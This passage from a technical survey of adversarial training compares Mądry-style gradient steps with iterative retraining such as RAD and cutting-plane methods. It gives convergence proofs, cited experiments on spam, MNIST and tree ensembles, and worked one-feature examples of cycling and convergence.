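| Ordinary | 89.0 | 20.4 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 26.7 |
| DDi | 87.9 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary, gradients scaled to length 1 | 88.6 | 53.0 |
| PGD, gradients scaled to length 1 | 88.6 | 64.5 |

DDi seems to triple the model's robustness, but most of the gain also appears without adversarial training if the gradients are scaled to length 1. This scaling made the model extremely overconfident, with an average confidence of about 99.97%. Changing a word then barely moved the probabilities, so the attack had little to guide its search, which is a form of gradient masking. An attacker can undo the masking by dividing the model's scores by a suitable constant before turning them into probabilities, which does not change any label. Doing this removed most of the apparent robustness. These tests used only text, so they do not show that DDi's early gains on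 CIFAR-10 have the same cause.

### Progress without descent at every step

Convex optimization offers a reason why a false corollary need not ruin the training method. Suppose the loss is convex in θ for every fixed δ, as it is for linear classifiers with the hinge loss or the log-loss. Let v be the gradient at any maximizer δ̄. For any other parameters θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, x + δ̄, y) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ).

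The first inequality holds because φ is the maximum over all perturbations, and the second because a convex function never lies below its tangent. A vector v with this property is called a subgradient of φ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that any one maximizer is therefore enough for the defender. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses the same result to train a network of separate learners that exchange information with their neighbors.

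A step against a subgradient can raise the loss, but it still tends to bring the parameters closer to the best ones. Let θ\* be a minimizer of φ. A step of size α changes the squared distance from θ to θ\* by at most

−2α(φ(θ) − φ(θ\*)) + α²‖v‖².

This is negative whenever α is small enough and θ is not yet optimal. Adding up these changes over many steps gives a bound on how far the lowest loss reached so far can be above the minimum:

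(R² + G² · Σ αₖ²) / (2 · Σ αₖ).

Here R is the distance from the starting point to θ\*, G is the largest subgradient length, and αₖ is the size of step k. The bound goes to zero if the steps shrink like 1/√k, but levels off at αG²/2 if every step has the same size α. Stochastic gradient descent has a similar guarantee on average.

In the example with two attacks, gradient descent starts at the origin and at each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of the loss under whichever attack is currently worse, beginning with A.

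| Step | Attack used | Parameters after the step | Robust loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | A | (0, −0.1) | 0 |
| 4 | A | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| 5 | B | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| 6 | A | (0, −0.2) | 0 |
| 7 | A | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0 |
| 8 | B | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.1 |
| 9 | A | (0, −0.3) | 0 |
| 10 | A | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 |

The robust loss goes up three times, but after ten steps it is lower than at the start. The parameters have moved along (−1, −3), the same direction DDi would give. Training used A seven times and B three times, which matches DDi's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 without computing them. For linear classifiers, Feng and Paudice likewise found that the robust loss can rise infinitely often while the classifier's weights still converge to the right direction.

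### What is proved for networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so the argument about subgradients does not directly apply. Cevher cites a result that deciding whether a min-max point exists is NP-hard in general, even for smooth objectives.

Adversarial training avoids some of this difficulty by attacking the network again before each update. If the attacker and the defender instead take simultaneous gradient steps of size α on the loss θδ, with no limit on δ, each round multiplies the squared distance of (θ, δ) from the solution (0, 0) by 1 + α², and the pair spirals outward. If δ must lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker finds the exact maximum each time, the defender is minimizing |θ| and converges with shrinking steps.

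*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves a guarantee for losses that are not convex. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate and that the attack always comes within a fixed tolerance of the maximum loss. Training then reaches a point where a smoothed version of the robust loss is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on the tolerance. This holds even when several attacked inputs tie for the highest loss. However, ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption, PGD is not guaranteed to come within any fixed tolerance of the maximum, and the robust loss may still be high where it is flat.

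Some results also show that the loss becomes small, but they need stronger assumptions. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study networks so wide that training barely moves the parameters from their random starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its parameters, which makes the loss almost convex. They prove that the loss under the training attack comes close to the lowest achievable robust loss, and that this lowest value is close to zero. The first result holds even for a weak attack, so it does not guarantee robustness to a stronger one.

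Gao's analysis requires a network width that grows exponentially with the number of input features. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to polynomial growth for ReLU networks with well-separated training examples. Its proof also keeps the parameters near their starting values, whereas in practice they usually move much further.

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, give results for two-layer networks of any width and with any starting values, and they bound the number of training steps needed. However, they assume that a linear classifier can separate the data.

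Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's loss. If z is the margin, the log-loss log(1 + exp(−z)) is almost flat when z is large, so an attack on a confidently classified example starts with a tiny gradient. They reflect the loss about the origin to get −log(1 + exp(z)), which is steep when z is large. With this loss, they can prove that PGD converges in the inner problem as well.

More recent work also examines which features the network learns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data that contains sparse features robust to perturbation and dense features that are fragile. They prove that ordinary training mainly learns the fragile features, while gradient-based adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the fragile ones. The result depends on this data structure and on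 a smoothed ReLU.

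## Iterative retraining on adversarial examples

In iterative retraining, the defender trains a classifier, attacks it, adds the successful adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again on the larger set. The defender repeats this cycle until the attack produces no new adversarial examples. Adversarial training instead uses each attacked input for one parameter update and then discards it.

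The training data does not need to be marked to show which examples came from an attack, so the defender can use any learning algorithm, including decision trees, whose scores have no useful gradient. Any program or person that returns an altered input can serve as the attack.

Operators of spam filters have long retrained them on fresh spam. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) call this a weak solution because spammers adapt quickly and someone has to label many new messages. Generating synthetic attacks avoids the labeling, since each altered example keeps its original label. But Li and Vorobeychik add that retraining once on these attacks doesn't give much robustness either. The attacker can look for a way across the new classifier's boundary.

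### How long earlier methods kept an attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replaced a random part of it with newly generated ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. They compared this to hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers find training images that a model gets wrong and emphasize them in another round of training.

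Their small network mislabeled fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. A network of the same size mislabeled 1.6% when trained with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These figures are for unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the network became harder to attack. The network improved only when the researchers also attacked the outputs of its hidden layers, with a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer.

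Each of those attacks required a slow optimization. The one-step attack FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new examples at every update, so they needed no pool. They weighted the losses on the original and attacked inputs equally. This training made the network more resistant to FGSM and cut its error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random changes of up to the same size was much less effective against FGSM, which still fooled two networks trained that way 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the network trained on FGSM examples.

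In these tests, adversarial examples computed on the original network still fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on that network itself.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) applied the idea to boosted decision trees in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. A boosted model adds up the scores of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The attack changes one pixel at a time, each time making the change that moves the score furthest toward the wrong label. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, the researchers attacked all 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each image. They trained the next tree on the original images and the new adversarial ones, then discarded the adversarial ones. Training used more than 11 million adversarial images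 in total, but no more than 24,000 images in any round.

Dropping attacks is less risky in boosting than in ordinary retraining, because the trees trained on them stay in the model. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original boosted model. An attacker also had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any of the seven other models tested. But training against one perturbation set had weakened the model against others. It was significantly easier to evade than the original when Kantchelian and colleagues measured changes in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

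A later method, *Treant* (2019), accounts for the attacker while building each tree instead of adding attacked examples to the data. Against the strongest attacker tested, its ROC AUC was about 10% to 20% higher than that of earlier methods for trees. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malicious input above a random benign one.

The oldest of these methods is also the closest to full retraining. Teo, Globerson and colleagues introduced it in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007) to train classifiers that ignore harmless transformations, such as shifting a digit by a pixel. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the transformation with the highest loss. If that loss exceeds the loss of every transformation already on the example's list by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm adds the new transformation to the list and retrains. Only the transformation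 with the highest loss on each list counts toward the training loss. Optimization researchers call this approach column generation.

Teo and colleagues tested column generation on a spam collection, with an attacker who could multiply up to 10 word counts by factors between 0.5 and 8. Accuracy on the collection's own test emails was 83.7%, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary hinge loss. On handwritten digits, they compared the method with adding every transformed copy to the training data in advance. Both improved accuracy, but column generation produced a model with about half as many support vectors, the training points that determine the boundary.

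### The RAD algorithm

Li and colleagues turned retraining into RAD, a general procedure with a guarantee. RAD takes a labeled training set, a learning algorithm and an attack O. For a model with parameters θ and an original malicious input x, O(θ, x) is the input the attacker would send instead, or x itself if no change is worth making.

RAD keeps a list of versions of each malicious example, which at first contains only the original. It then works as follows:

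1. Train a model on the benign examples and every version on every list.
2. For each malicious example xᵢ, attack the new model to get x′ = O(θ, xᵢ). The attack always changes the original, so changes do not pile up from one round to the next.
3. If x′ is not yet on the list for that example, add it with the label "malicious".
4. If no list has grown, stop and return the model. Otherwise go back to step 1.

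The goal is a low adversarial risk, which Li's group define as

Σ over benign i of L(θ, xᵢ, −1) + Σ over malicious i of L(θ, O(θ, xᵢ), +1) + a penalty on large weights.

Adversarial risk differs from the robust loss of the min-max objective in two ways. Only malicious inputs change, because the senders of legitimate email are not trying to evade the filter. The attacker also pursues its own goal, so O(θ, xᵢ) need not be the change that maximizes the defender's loss.

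Minimizing this risk directly is hard because the attacker's choice changes with θ, sometimes abruptly. RAD instead trains on a fixed set of examples in each round, which is an ordinary learning problem.

### An upper bound on adversarial risk

Li and colleagues prove that when RAD stops, its training loss is at least as high as the lowest adversarial risk that any parameters can achieve. Let R(θ) be the loss on the final training set, including the penalty on large weights, and let θ̄ be the final parameters, which minimize R. The proof has three steps:

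1. RAD stopped because the attack on the final model found nothing new. For every malicious example, the attacker's choice O(θ̄, xᵢ) is therefore already on the list, and R(θ̄) includes its loss.
2. R(θ̄) also includes the losses on all the other stored versions of the malicious examples. Losses are never negative, so leaving these out can't raise the total. What remains is exactly the adversarial risk of θ̄, so that risk is at most R(θ̄).
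3. The adversarial risk of θ̄ cannot be lower than the lowest achievable risk. Since θ̄ minimizes R, every other θ has a training loss at least as high as R(θ̄), so the bound holds for all θ.

The second step is the most useful to a defender because it shows that if the final training loss is small, the trained model has a small adversarial risk on the training data. It does not require θ̄ to be a true minimizer, so it also applies to neural networks, provided the attack is exact.

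The bound can be loose, because R counts every stored version of an example while the attacker sends only one. Suppose the attacker always picks the change with the highest loss and training finds the true minimum. After T rounds, each list holds at most T versions. For the best possible model, no version has a higher loss than the attacker's choice, so its training loss is at most T times its adversarial risk. The model that RAD returns has a training loss no higher than this, so its adversarial risk is at most T times the lowest achievable. RAD usually stops after 5 to 20 rounds, so this reasoning still allows an adversarial risk several times the lowest achievable.

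A small example shows how RAD can miss the best model. The defender chooses one of three detectors, and the attacker can send a malicious file in its original form or as version A or B. The table gives the defender's loss in each case.

| Detector | Original | Version A | Version B | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

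RAD first trains on the original alone and picks detector 1, and the attacker responds with A. RAD then trains on the original and A and picks detector 2, which has the lowest total loss, 0.3. The attacker responds with B. When RAD trains on all three versions, the total losses of detectors 1, 2 and 3 are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5, so it picks detector 2 again. The attacker's best response is still B, which RAD has already trained on, so RAD stops. The final training loss of 1.1 is above the lowest achievable risk of 0.5, as the proof requires. But detector 2 has a risk of 0.8, which is higher than detector 3's.

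### What the guarantee requires

Each round can add another copy of every malicious example, so malicious examples may come to outnumber benign ones. Li and colleagues warn that removing or reweighting the added examples to restore the balance loses the guarantee.

The three detectors show why. If the defender keeps only the newest attack, it trains on the original and B in the third round. Detector 1 then has the lowest total, the attacker goes back to A, and the defender alternates between detectors 1 and 2 forever. If the defender keeps every version but weights each by one third, RAD still returns detector 2. Detector 2's training loss is now about 0.37, which is less than 0.5 and so no longer an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk.

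RAD always stops when the number of possible inputs is finite, because the lists cannot grow forever. With continuous features, the attack could return a slightly different vector every time, so RAD might never stop.

Finally, the attack must find the attacker's best change exactly, and that change must be unique. If two changes suit the attacker equally well, RAD may store one while a real attacker uses the other, which could cause the defender a higher loss. The best change is unique when the features are continuous, the score is linear and the cost of changes is strictly convex. In other cases, it may be impractical to find. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble assigns a given label to at least one input is NP-complete.

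For attacks that sometimes fail, Li's group prove a weaker result. Suppose there are B malicious examples, and on each one the search misses the attacker's best change with probability q. The group measure adversarial risk by the number of errors, since a missed attack can add at most one error but might add a very large loss. With probability at least 1 − p, the lowest achievable risk is then at most the final training loss plus

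Bq + ½ · (u + √(u² + 8Bqu)), where u = ln(1/p).

The term Bq is the expected number of misses, and the rest allows for more misses than expected by chance. With 1,000 malicious examples, a miss rate of 1% and p = 0.05, the addition comes to about 19 errors. q has to be estimated, and the usual miss rate may be too low an estimate for the last round, because RAD stops when the search finds nothing new and a failed search makes stopping more likely.

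### Experiments on spam and digits

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with SMA, a solver that minimizes adversarial risk more directly. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) introduced SMA, which uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables represent which attack each attacker would choose against the current weights, so the program accounts for how changing the weights can change that choice. The solver starts with a few possible attacks and adds more as it finds them. To keep the program manageable, the researchers also grouped the malicious examples into 100 clusters, so the benchmark is itself partly approximate.

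SMA could handle only 10 to 30 features. On email from the Enron Corporation, with 30 binary features, RAD ran much faster than SMA and its F1 score was nearly as high. The F1 score combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam. The two scores were closest when the attacker faced a substantial penalty for making changes. An ordinary support vector machine was much easier to evade than either method.

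The researchers then trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers, each with and without RAD, using 2,000 word frequencies from the Enron emails and the 784 pixels of MNIST digits as features. RAD kept accuracy high almost regardless of the attacker's penalty for changing features, while the models trained without it did worse as the penalty fell, especially on the emails. RAD was never significantly worse on unaltered data, and was sometimes better.

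These results probably overstate the protection. In most of the tests, the attacker used the same coordinate-greedy search that had generated the training examples, so a better search might succeed more often.

Retraining can also seem to work partly because it shrinks the classifier's scores. The attacker is assumed to minimize the sum of the score and the cost of the changes. Suppose a change costs 1.5 and lowers the score from 1 to −1. The attacker makes the change because the score falls by 2. If the defender halves every score, the same change lowers the score by only 1, so it is no longer worth its cost, even though the boundary has not moved and the change would still evade the detector. However, Li and colleagues report similar results for attackers with a fixed budget for changes, who are unaffected by the scale of the scores.

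Two other tests used attackers unlike the one in training. In the first, the defender assumed the wrong formula for the attacker's costs, and RAD still protected the classifier. The second used an earlier experiment in which people tried to get 10 spam and phishing emails past a filter. Li's group used a model of their behavior as the attack in RAD, then tested the retrained filter on the emails the people had written. The retrained filter was significantly more robust than the ordinary one, though 10 original emails are a small sample, and the human attackers were much less effective than the automated search.

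### Counting only the worst stored attack

RAD missed the best of the three detectors because it summed the losses on all the stored versions. Cutting-plane methods, which are much older, use the maximum instead. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a general form for robust optimization. The method alternates between finding the best solution for a stored list of scenarios and searching for a scenario that is worse for that solution than any on the list, which it then adds.

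With the three detectors, this method picks detector 1 and then detector 2, as RAD does. Once the list holds all three versions, the detectors' highest losses are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the method picks detector 3, the best choice.

The maximum loss over a list of stored attacks can't exceed the maximum over all allowed attacks. Minimizing the maximum over the stored attacks therefore gives a lower bound on the best achievable worst-case loss, whereas RAD gives an upper bound. In the example, the lower bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.5. If the search finds nothing worse than the stored attacks, the lower bound equals the model's actual worst-case loss, so no other model can have a lower one.

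Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method converges to a robust optimum if the problem is convex in the defender's variables and the worst-case search is exact. They report that it typically needs about 10 rounds. If each round starts from the previous solution, the total effort, excluding the worst-case searches, is often three or four times that of solving the problem without uncertainty. With an approximate search, they can only say that the solution would be correct if the search had been exact.

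*An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) extends these methods by combining cutting sets with branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems. The combined method finds the global optimum for some problems whose constraints are neither convex nor concave in the uncertain quantities.

Teo's column generation also counts only the worst stored version, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it is not equivalent to retraining, as Teo's group had suggested it was. The maximum gives the better guarantee when the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss and the classifier is linear. If the attacker has a different goal, it might not use a stored attack against the new model, so the maximum over the list can exceed the true risk and is no longer a lower bound. SMA needs its binary variables to handle this case.

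The sum also lets the defender use existing learning software without changing it, because RAD passes the versions of a file to the algorithm as separate training examples. To use the maximum, the algorithm would have to know which versions belong to the same file and compare their losses during training.

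## Whether adversarial training is retraining

In iterative retraining, the defender keeps a growing collection of attacks and refits the model to all of it. Mądry and colleagues instead attack a batch, take one gradient step and discard the attacked inputs. Tong and colleagues count this method as both robust optimization and retraining. They call it retraining provided that stochastic gradient descent "simply continues by processing adversarial examples as they are added". They make this claim in their survey of related work and do not prove it. Elsewhere, they give "adversarial training" as another name for iterative retraining.

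Li and colleagues had already made a similar remark about their retraining procedure, RAD. They noted that a defender using stochastic gradient descent needs to take steps only on the newly added malicious examples and can add these one at a time.

In their own experiments, Tong's group refit support vector machines instead of using this version. In the runs that attacked real PDF files, they kept all 10,062 original training files and added at most 40 attacked files per round, for about ten rounds. Mądry's networks, by contrast, trained only on altered images.

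### Three premises

The claim depends on three premises:

1. Attacking a batch produces new adversarial examples.
2. Updating the network on those examples is an ordinary training step.
3. Continuing from the current parameters counts as retraining.

The first premise is true if "new" means newly computed. PGD starts from a random point, and the network has changed since the last attack on the same image, so the result is usually different. But exact repeats are common with a linear classifier, because the worst l-infinity change depends only on the signs of the weights. With two features and nonzero weights, each example has only four possible attacks. RAD ignores a repeated attack, while adversarial training takes another step on it.

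The second premise holds without qualification. The update treats PGD's change δ as a constant, so the gradient is the same one stochastic gradient descent would compute if x + δ were in the training set.

The third premise depends on what "retraining" means. It can mean running the learning algorithm to completion on the enlarged training set, as RAD does in each round, or continuing to train on different data. Under Tong's condition, the word has the second meaning, so the claim is nearly true by definition.

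### Same update, same objective or same final model

If a defender adds one batch of attacks, takes one gradient step on that batch alone, and then attacks the next batch, the defender is both retraining in Tong's sense and running Mądry's training loop. The two methods are therefore equivalent in that they make the same updates.

It does not follow that RAD and adversarial training minimize the same objective. RAD minimizes the sum of the losses on every stored version of every example. Mądry's steps aim to lower the average worst-case loss, in which each example counts once and an old attack matters only if it is still the worst one. Nor does it follow that the two methods produce the same final model. They differ in four ways:

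| | RAD | Mądry's adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Kept | Discarded |
| Training after each attack | Full refit | One step |
| Starting point | Fresh or current parameters | Current parameters |
| Clean data | Kept | Replaced by attacked versions |

Discarding old attacks keeps the training set from growing with each pass. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes through them, a defender who kept every attacked image would end up with five million, and each full refit would have to go through all those collected so far.

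A full refit reaches the same model from any starting point if the training loss has a single minimum, as it does for a support vector machine with a squared penalty on its weights. A neural network's loss has many minima, so a refit from random parameters may produce a different model than a refit from the current parameters. A defender who takes only one step per attack has to continue from the current parameters, because restarting from the same initial parameters each time would never move the model more than one step away from them.

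Continuing also preserves some information about the discarded attacks. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) describes both methods with one general algorithm, whose update rule may use the clean data, all past attacks or only the latest ones. One case is the perceptron, a simple linear classifier that starts with zero weights. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender multiplies the attacked input by its label (+1 or −1) and adds the result to the weights. The final weights are therefore the sum of all the successful attacks, each multiplied by its label. But each attack's contribution stays fixed once added, and the defender never checks whether the current model still resists that attack.

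### An example with one feature

An example with a single feature shows the effect of these differences. Suppose there are two training points, 0.5 with label +1 and −0.5 with label −1. The classifier's score is w·x, with no offset, and the attacker may move each point by up to 1. The defender minimizes the average hinge loss plus a penalty of 0.125w².

Let u = y·x, which is positive when a point lies on its own class's side of zero. Both unaltered points have u = 0.5, and their hinge loss is max(0, 1 − w·u). If w is positive, the worst attack moves each point inward, across zero to u = −0.5. If w is negative, the worst attack moves each point outward, to u = 1.5. Under the worst attack, the defender's objective is

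1 + 0.5w + 0.125w² for positive w, and 1 + 1.5|w| + 0.125w² for negative w.

Both expressions are lowest at w = 0, where the objective equals 1. The minimax answer is to ignore the feature, because the attacker can move either point across zero.

Ordinary training gives w = 2. The defender then attacks this model, refits it on only the latest attacked points, and repeats both steps.

| Refit | Position u of the training points | Weight after refitting |
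|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (unaltered) | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |

The weights alternate between −2 and 2/3 forever. Each retrained classifier fits the last attack perfectly, which makes the opposite attack the best one. At w = −2, the classifier mislabels even the two unaltered points.

The defender again starts from w = 2, but takes only one gradient step after each attack, with step k having size 1/k. When the hinge loss is positive, the gradient is −u + 0.25w.

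| Step | Position u after the attack | Gradient | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −1.50 | 0.17 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The weight keeps crossing zero, but the crossings get smaller. After step 1,000 it is within about 0.0015 of the minimax answer. The attacks are the same two as in the refitting cycle, and the defender discards them in the same way. The only difference is how far the defender moves the weight before the next attack.

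Now the defender uses RAD's rule, which keeps all the attacks and sums their losses, on both classes. The first fit gives w = 2, and the attack adds copies of the points, placed at u = −0.5. For any w between −2 and 2, the losses on the original and attacked versions add up to 2, so the penalty alone determines the second fit, which gives w = 0.

At w = 0 every attack causes the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one the attacker chooses. If the attacker leaves the points where they are or moves them inward to −0.5, RAD has nothing new to add and stops at the minimax answer. If the attacker moves them outward to 1.5, RAD adds those versions and refits, which gives w = 2/3. The best attack on that model is the inward one, which is already on the list, so RAD stops there with a worst-case objective of 1.39 instead of 1.

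A defender who counts only the worst stored version of each point, as cutting-plane methods do, also gets w = 2 and then w = 0. Adding the outward attack leaves w at 0, because the maximum loss over the stored versions is still lowest there.

### Clean data and repeated attacks

In this example, the result also depends on whether the defender keeps the clean points. The next table shows five rules, all with full refits. It assumes that the attacker leaves the points in place when w = 0.

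| Training data after the first fit | Successive weights |
|---|---|
| Latest attacks only | 2, −2, 2/3, −2, 2/3, … |
| Clean points and latest attacks, summed | 2, 0, 2, 0, … |
| All attacks without clean points, summed | 2, −2, 2/3, then stops |
| Clean points and all attacks, summed | 2, 0, then stops |
| Clean points and all attacks, maximum | 2, 0, then stops |

Keeping old attacks ends the cycle, but without the clean points the summing rule stops at the wrong weight. The remaining points are one inward version at −0.5 and one outward version at 1.5. Although they are counted equally, the outward version has three times as much influence on the weight, so the defender ends up with a positive weight.

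Single steps avoid this by using some attacks more often than others. An outward attack raises the weight about three times as far as an inward attack lowers it, so in the long run about three attacks in four are inward. The average position of the attacked points is then

0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0,

which gives the classifier no reason to use the feature. RAD loses these proportions because it stores each attack only once.

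A defender who retrains can restore the proportions by storing repeated attacks and averaging over everything stored. Without the clean points, the weights are then 2, −2, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and in later refits they deviate less and less from zero. This resembles fictitious play, a game-theory method in which a player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In this example, full refits can lead to the same model as Mądry's single steps, but only if the defender keeps every attack and counts how often each one occurred.

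### Why RAD's guarantee does not transfer

RAD's upper bound on adversarial risk holds only if the defender keeps every attack in the training set. Mądry and colleagues discard every attacked input after one step, so the bound does not apply to their final model.

In the one-feature example, the bound fails by a wide margin. When the defender refits on the latest attacks and reaches w = 2/3, the hinge loss on the training points is zero and the whole training objective is 0.06. If RAD's bound applied, the lowest achievable worst-case objective would be at most 0.06, but it is 1. The next attack raises this model's objective to 1.39.

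In Mądry's method, the defender measures the loss on attacks against the current model before each update. If the attack is exact, the average of these losses over all training examples is the model's robust loss. With PGD, the measured loss may be too low. RAD's training loss, by contrast, may be several times higher than the robust loss. A defender can run the same check on any finished model, including one that RAD produced.

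Adversarial training lacks a fixed objective that it can minimize to completion. In the RAD version, the defender can train any learning algorithm on a set of labeled examples and know what a low loss on that set would mean once the procedure stops. With Mądry's method, the training data changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem and the related results on convex losses justify this method instead, and they concern small steps on newly generated attacks.

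### Refits that never settle

The cycle between −2 and 2/3 is a small case of a general result by Balcan and colleagues. They study linear classifiers with the hinge loss, a squared penalty on the weights and an l-infinity attacker. The features are independent given the label, and each feature's mean in one class is the negative of its mean in the other. They treat adversarial training as a game of alternating best responses. The attacker makes the worst change to every example, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the attacked data, ignoring all earlier data.

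A feature is non-robust here if its average is no larger than ε, so that the attacker can cancel or reverse the difference between the classes. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the classifier refitted after the attack must give it a weight of zero or less, and if the weight was negative, the new one must be zero or more.

The weights could still converge if those on the non-robust features shrank to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this does not happen for data with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. The proof assumes that the attacker can move each weak feature by more than twice its average, and that both the number of weak features and the penalty on the weights are large enough. Under these conditions, every refit gives the weak features a substantial share of the total weight. The signs of their weights keep changing, so the classifier never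 converges.

The game does have a stable solution, in which the attacker moves the non-robust features just far enough to give them an average of zero in both classes, rather than making the largest allowed change. The classifier's best response is to give these features zero weight, and the attacker then cannot gain by moving them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier. In the one-feature example, the single steps also produced attacks with an average of zero, by mixing inward and outward moves over time.

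The result was tested on artificial data. One feature matched the correct label 70% of the time and had the opposite value otherwise. The other features were weak, each with a mean of 0.01 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.01. With about 2,000 such features, their sum separates the classes almost perfectly, because its mean is about 45 standard deviations from zero. An attack with ε = 0.02 changes each mean from 0.01 to −0.01, so the weak features are as informative as before but point to the wrong label.

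The researchers compared alternating training with direct minimization, which puts the formula for the worst attack into the loss.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating attacks and refits | 100% | 0% |
| Direct minimization | 70% | 70% |

The directly trained classifier relied mainly on the one feature the attacker could not reverse. The alternating classifier kept using the weak features, and its weights continued to fluctuate.

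These results depend on simplified data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, object that the features inside a deep network are related to one another, which violates the independence assumption. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume both players find their exact best response each time, while in practice PGD and stochastic gradient descent only approximate these responses. This second limitation is the important one for the question of equivalence, because their theorem concerns a defender who refits completely after each attack, whereas Mądry's defender takes one step.

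### How many steps to take per attack

Balcan and colleagues used MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 to test the effect of the number of gradient steps. They trained linear classifiers on 8,000 images for 50 rounds, with ε = 64/255. In the main test, the defender took five gradient steps per round. By round 10, direct minimization had reached about 80% accuracy under attack, and alternating training about 20%. The alternating classifier's weights were also changing almost three times as much between rounds.

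They then varied the number of steps per attack. With one step, the two methods reached similar accuracy under attack. A second step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Direct minimization improved slightly with more steps.

The match at one step is expected. For a linear classifier with no zero weights, the gradient at the worst input equals the gradient of the loss after substituting the attack formula, so one step per attack is the same as one step of direct minimization. The methods differ at the second step, when the alternating defender reuses an attack on the old weights, while the formula gives the worst attack on the new ones.

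In the one-feature example with a fixed step size of 0.1, the weight eventually stays between about −0.05 and 0.15 if the defender takes one step per attack. With five steps per attack, it can range from about −0.24 to 0.71. As the number of steps increases, the defender gets closer to a full refit, and the weight gets closer to cycling between −2 and 2/3.

These experiments support Tong's claim under its stated condition and show that the claim depends heavily on that condition. Descent must continue, and the defender must renew the attack before the model changes much. A defender who runs descent on each batch of attacks until the loss stops falling would satisfy the condition as worded but could end up in Balcan's cycle.

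### Keeping every attack can also be slow

Balcan's cycle arises because the defender forgets old attacks, but remembering them all does not guarantee fast progress. Charles and colleagues study a defender who keeps the clean data and every past attack, and after each round picks any linear classifier that labels all of these examples correctly. The attacks are l2 perturbations of size α, and some classifier is assumed to separate the classes with a margin γ larger than α, measured from the boundary to the nearest clean example. Complete robustness on the training data is therefore possible, unlike in the one-feature example.

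They prove that in the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the number of features, even with just two training points. Suppose a classifier's margin is only a tenth of α. Attacking it adds points that it gets wrong, so the defender must choose another classifier. Among those with the same margin, the new points rule out only the ones whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the old direction. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.1, so the defender can go through them one by one, fitting every stored point perfectly each time but gaining no robustness.

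Gradient steps on fresh attacks avoid this problem. If every clean example has length at most 1, the perceptron version reaches a margin of at least α after no more than

((1 + α)/(γ − α))²

updates. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, that is 25 updates, however many features there are. For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at most polynomial in 1/(γ − α). Gradient descent on clean data alone can need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin, so the speed comes from combining gradient steps with attacks.

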